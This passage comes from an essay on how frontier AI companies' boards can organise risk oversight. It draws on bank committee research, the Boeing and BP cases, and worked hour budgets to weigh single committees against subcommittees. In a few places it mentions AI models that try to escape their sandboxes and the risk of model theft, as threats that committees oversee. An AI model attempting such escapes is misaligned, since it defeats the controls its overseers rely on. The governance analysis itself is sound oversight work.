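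However, the committees that six AI companies promised under the White House Accord resemble the ones Dodd-Frank required, since some of the companies may be creating them mainly to keep that promise. Regulators also read the minutes of bank committees, an advantage the AI companies' committees lack. Even a full set of controls can fail. *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (Bank Director, 2012) points out that JPMorgan had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer when its London traders lost billions in 2012.

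Compliance can also take up much of a committee's time. The chairs in the interviews estimated that regulatory matters accounted for 54 percent of their meeting time on average. An AI company's committee could likewise spend about half its meeting time on compliance with the Accord.

### What happens when a board divides the work

Dodd-Frank also produced the closest thing to an experiment on splitting a committee. Before the law, a single audit committee oversaw both accounts and risk at many banks. *Audit Committee Oversight and Bank Financial Reporting Quality* (Chronopoulos, Rempoutsika and Wilson, 2021) used data from 2007 to 2016 to compare banks that had to move risk to a separate committee with banks that had already done so.

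The researchers judged the quality of a bank's accounts by the money it set aside for bad loans. Managers have some freedom in choosing this amount and can use it to make profits look steadier than they are. After the split, the amounts at the affected banks moved closer to what would be expected from their loans. The researchers attribute this to audit committees having fewer and simpler tasks. They also found that reporting was worse where audit committee members were busy with other committees or other banks' boards.

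There is some evidence that audit committees did their remaining work better after a separate committee took over risk. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no sign that the new risk committees oversaw risk better than the old arrangement had. For an AI company, this suggests that a cybersecurity subcommittee might help mostly by giving the main committee more time for release decisions. It also suggests that the company would gain little if the same few directors sat on every committee.

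Dividing the work may also mean that directors learn less. In *Death by Committee*, Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin studied how much of a board's work takes place in committees that include only outside directors. By 2010, meetings of these committees made up 45 percent of board activity in their sample. Where that proportion rose, outside directors seemed to know less about the company, judging by their purchases of its stock. The market reacted less favorably to these purchases, and they performed worse over the following months. A one-standard-deviation increase in the proportion also went with a 0.72 percent worse market reaction when the company announced an acquisition.

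Adams and colleagues attribute this to how executives respond to losing their vote. An executive who sits on a committee has good reason to share what she knows. If she attends only by invitation, she can still influence the decision by choosing what to tell the members, so she may withhold information.

The research subcommittee proposed earlier would put the head of research in this position. Her conflict of interest is still a good reason not to give her a vote, but the directors should expect her to be less frank, and should rely more on embedded evaluators and conversations with her staff. Adams and colleagues also measured what was good for shareholders, and a committee that does its job well may lower the company's value by blocking a profitable but dangerous model.

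### Boeing and BP

Advocates and critics of safety committees often cite Boeing and BP rather than banks, whose failures rarely kill people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety when two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Shareholders sued the directors, alleging that the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk and that the board set aside no regular time to discuss safety. In 2021 a Delaware court let the suit proceed, relying on the Blue Bell decision, and the directors later settled for $237.5 million.

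Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, though nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place.

BP's board had a Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting an enormous oil spill. The company had also had a warning five years earlier, when an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. After that explosion, the board appointed an outside expert to monitor safety improvements, but his job covered BP's US refineries and not its offshore wells.

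Boeing's case shows that directors can hear very little about the most important danger in their business when no committee is responsible for it. A committee might still have failed to prevent the crashes, because its members would have had to find out about the software and recognize the danger, and even the aviation regulator had not fully understood what the software could do. The new committee may have prevented other accidents, so the 2024 accident doesn't prove that it was useless.

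BP's case shows that having a committee is not enough, and that a committee's remit can focus too narrowly on the last accident. After a breach like the one at Hugging Face, an AI company could make the same mistake by creating a subcommittee to oversee hacking tests while the next incident develops in internal deployment.

People discuss Boeing and BP because they had disasters, so neither case shows how much a safety committee changes the chance of one. To estimate the effect, one would also have to count the aircraft makers and oil companies that had no disasters and find out which of them had a safety committee. The two cases are still useful for finding ways that oversight can fail.

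### What experts have recommended

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues published a survey of experts on good practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 statements in the survey, including one that such companies should have a board risk committee.

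The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that specialists supported board risk committees before most AI companies had one. But agreement with 50 recommendations doesn't show which ones respondents would give up if a company could manage only ten. Respondents were also judging an arrangement that hardly any AI company had tried, and their agreement that a company should have a committee is not evidence for or against dividing it.

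A more recent CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, by four people who advise boards or teach management, recommends spreading AI oversight across a company's existing committees instead of giving it all to a new one. For example, the risk committee would deal with controls and the audit committee with the accuracy of public statements.

Their advice is mainly for companies that use AI. At an insurer, AI may affect hiring, pricing and fraud detection in separate ways, so it makes sense for different committees to oversee them. At a company that builds frontier models, theft, misuse and escapes can all involve the same model. If a different committee oversees each danger, the full board has to work out how the dangers are connected. They quote Nora Denzel, a director of the chipmaker AMD, who asks of AI policies, "who owns the outcome", a question that gets harder to answer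 as more committees share the work.

### Counting the hours

Without direct evidence, a board can start by working out whether its committee has enough time. Suppose a risk committee has five members and meets four times a year for three hours, which gives it 12 hours. All the figures in this example are invented. The work looks like this:

| Work | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Eight release decisions, one hour each | 8 |
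| Risk and capability thresholds | 4 |
| Assessment methods | 4 |
| Security | 4 |
| Incidents | 4 |
| Total | 24 |

The committee has half the time it needs. It will probably rush every item rather than leave half of them off the agenda, and each release decision will get 30 minutes.

A security subcommittee would barely help. It would take over the four hours of security work, but the main committee would still need perhaps half an hour each quarter to hear its report and ask questions. That leaves the main committee with 22 hours of work and only 12 hours of meetings. Meeting eight times a year instead of four would give the main committee enough time for all the work, without a subcommittee. If each hour in a meeting takes three hours of reading, a member would spend 96 hours a year on the committee, or about 12 working days, which is a lot for a part-time director but manageable.

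If the company also wants directors to review large training runs, which takes another 12 hours, a single committee would need 36 hours of meetings. To divide the work, the company might create two subcommittees of three members each, one for security and one for research. The security subcommittee meets for eight hours a year so it can go into more detail than the main committee did.

| | One committee | Main committee and two subcommittees |
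|---|---|---|
| Main committee, five members | 36 hours each, 180 in all | 24 hours each, 120 in all |
| Security, three members | None | 8 hours each, 24 in all |
| Research, three members | None | 12 hours each, 36 in all |
| Total hours for all directors | 180 | 180 |

The 24 hours for the main committee include two hours to discuss each subcommittee's reports. Security gets twice as much time, but the total stays at 180 hours because only three people, rather than five, attend each specialist meeting.

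However, dividing the committee saves its members time only if other directors fill some of the six new seats, and those directors have to know enough to be useful. If the same five directors fill all six, they still spend an average of 36 hours a year each in meetings. If one member of the main committee joins each subcommittee and four other directors take the remaining seats, the three members who sit only on the main committee spend 24 hours each. Delaware law makes it slightly harder to bring in other directors, because by default a committee that creates a subcommittee can appoint only its own members to it. A board that wants other directors to serve has to provide for this when it sets up the committee.

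The same calculation shows why a committee of two, like the one in Anthropic's filing, can't usefully split into subcommittees. If both directors sit on both subcommittees, each subcommittee has the same members as the committee it reports to. If each director takes one subcommittee alone, the director on security spends 32 hours in meetings instead of 36, and the director on research still spends 36. This saves four hours in total, but neither subcommittee has a second member to catch mistakes, and each director votes on releases after hearing half the evidence secondhand. A company with a two-member committee should add a third and fourth member before creating subcommittees.

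### Four ways to organize the work

A board's main options are to use a single committee, give that committee expert advisers, create subcommittees that report to the committee, or set up separate committees that report to the full board.

| Arrangement | Workload | Expertise | Confidentiality | Gaps between remits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One committee | Every member attends everything | Limited to what a few directors know | Few people see secrets | Fewest |
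| One committee with advisers | Advisers read the detail, but directors attend everything | Widest choice, since advisers need not be directors | Outsiders see some secrets | Few |
| Subcommittees | Falls for some members if other directors join | Specialist directors, if the company can find them | The most sensitive papers can go to three people | Some, which the main committee can settle |
| Separate committees | Falls most for the risk committee | Specialist directors, if the company can find them | Secrets spread when committees need each other's papers | Most, which only the full board can settle |

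For most AI companies, one committee with advisers is the best way to begin. Someone who has defended a company against state hackers is much easier to hire as an adviser for 15 days a year than to recruit as a director, with the legal duties and other work that involves. The committee can also replace an adviser when the technology changes. Because the same directors hear every adviser, they are more likely to notice when a model with dangerous capabilities is also at risk of being stolen.

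The main weakness of this arrangement is that an adviser has no vote and may hesitate to press a point. Directors can also defer to her without understanding her advice. It helps if she puts her advice in writing before the meeting and the committee records its reasons in the minutes whenever it goes against that advice.

Subcommittees provide directors who know a subject well and, unlike advisers, have the authority to demand answers about it. They may also keep secrets better, because the company can show a new training method that would help rivals to three people instead of the whole committee. But the main committee then has to vote without seeing the method, which requires more trust when fewer people have seen it.

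Separate committees make the most sense where the work is separate, as with financial accounts and model safety. They are a poor way to divide responsibility for a single model. Suppose the security committee considers a model safe to use inside the company because the sandbox is strong, and the research committee considers it safe because the model rarely tries to escape. Each committee may be relying on the other's judgment without knowing how uncertain that judgment is. A main risk committee above them could ask both for their evidence. Without one, the full board would have to do this while also handling the budget, hiring and the share price.

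### When to divide a committee

These comparisons suggest trying the cheaper solutions first. The committee should hold more meetings, pass routine matters back to management and hire advisers. If it still can't get through its agenda for two or three quarters in a row, a subcommittee is worth considering, provided that:

- the main committee has at least four members, and other qualified directors are willing to join the subcommittee
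- the subcommittee's work has its own measures and limits, so that members can tell when something is wrong without the main committee's papers
- at least one director sits on both bodies and has enough time for both
- only the main committee can approve a release
- the charter names the body that handles any problem nobody has assigned.

Protection against theft meets the second condition best, for the reasons given earlier. Research meets it less well, because members can't judge a training run without knowing which capability thresholds the model may cross and how reliable the tests are. So a company that can staff only one subcommittee should usually choose security and leave research to the main committee and its advisers. It should choose research instead if its security is already strong and its directors keep learning about large training runs only after they have started.

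Dividing oversight between committees can fail unnoticed, because each committee may still meet on time and keep good minutes. One way to check is to pick five recent incidents and ask each committee's chair, separately, who was responsible for overseeing the response. If two chairs claim the same incident, or each names the other, the committees' remits need rewriting. The company secretary can also record when the subcommittee and the main committee each learned of a serious problem. A delay of a day between them is fine, but if the main committee doesn't find out until its next quarterly meeting, the directors who decide on releases are learning of danger later than they did before the division.

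If the main committee has accepted every recommendation from the subcommittee for a year without asking for changes, its members may have stopped thinking about the subject. A director who doesn't sit on the security subcommittee should still be able to explain, without notes, how someone would most likely steal the company's best model. It is also a bad sign if management takes requests for more computing power to whichever body is more lenient at the time.

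The board should give each subcommittee an end date, perhaps two years after it starts, and require a vote to renew it. Before the vote, the members should list the decisions that turned out differently because the subcommittee existed. If they can't name any, the board should close the subcommittee and use the time for the main committee's work.
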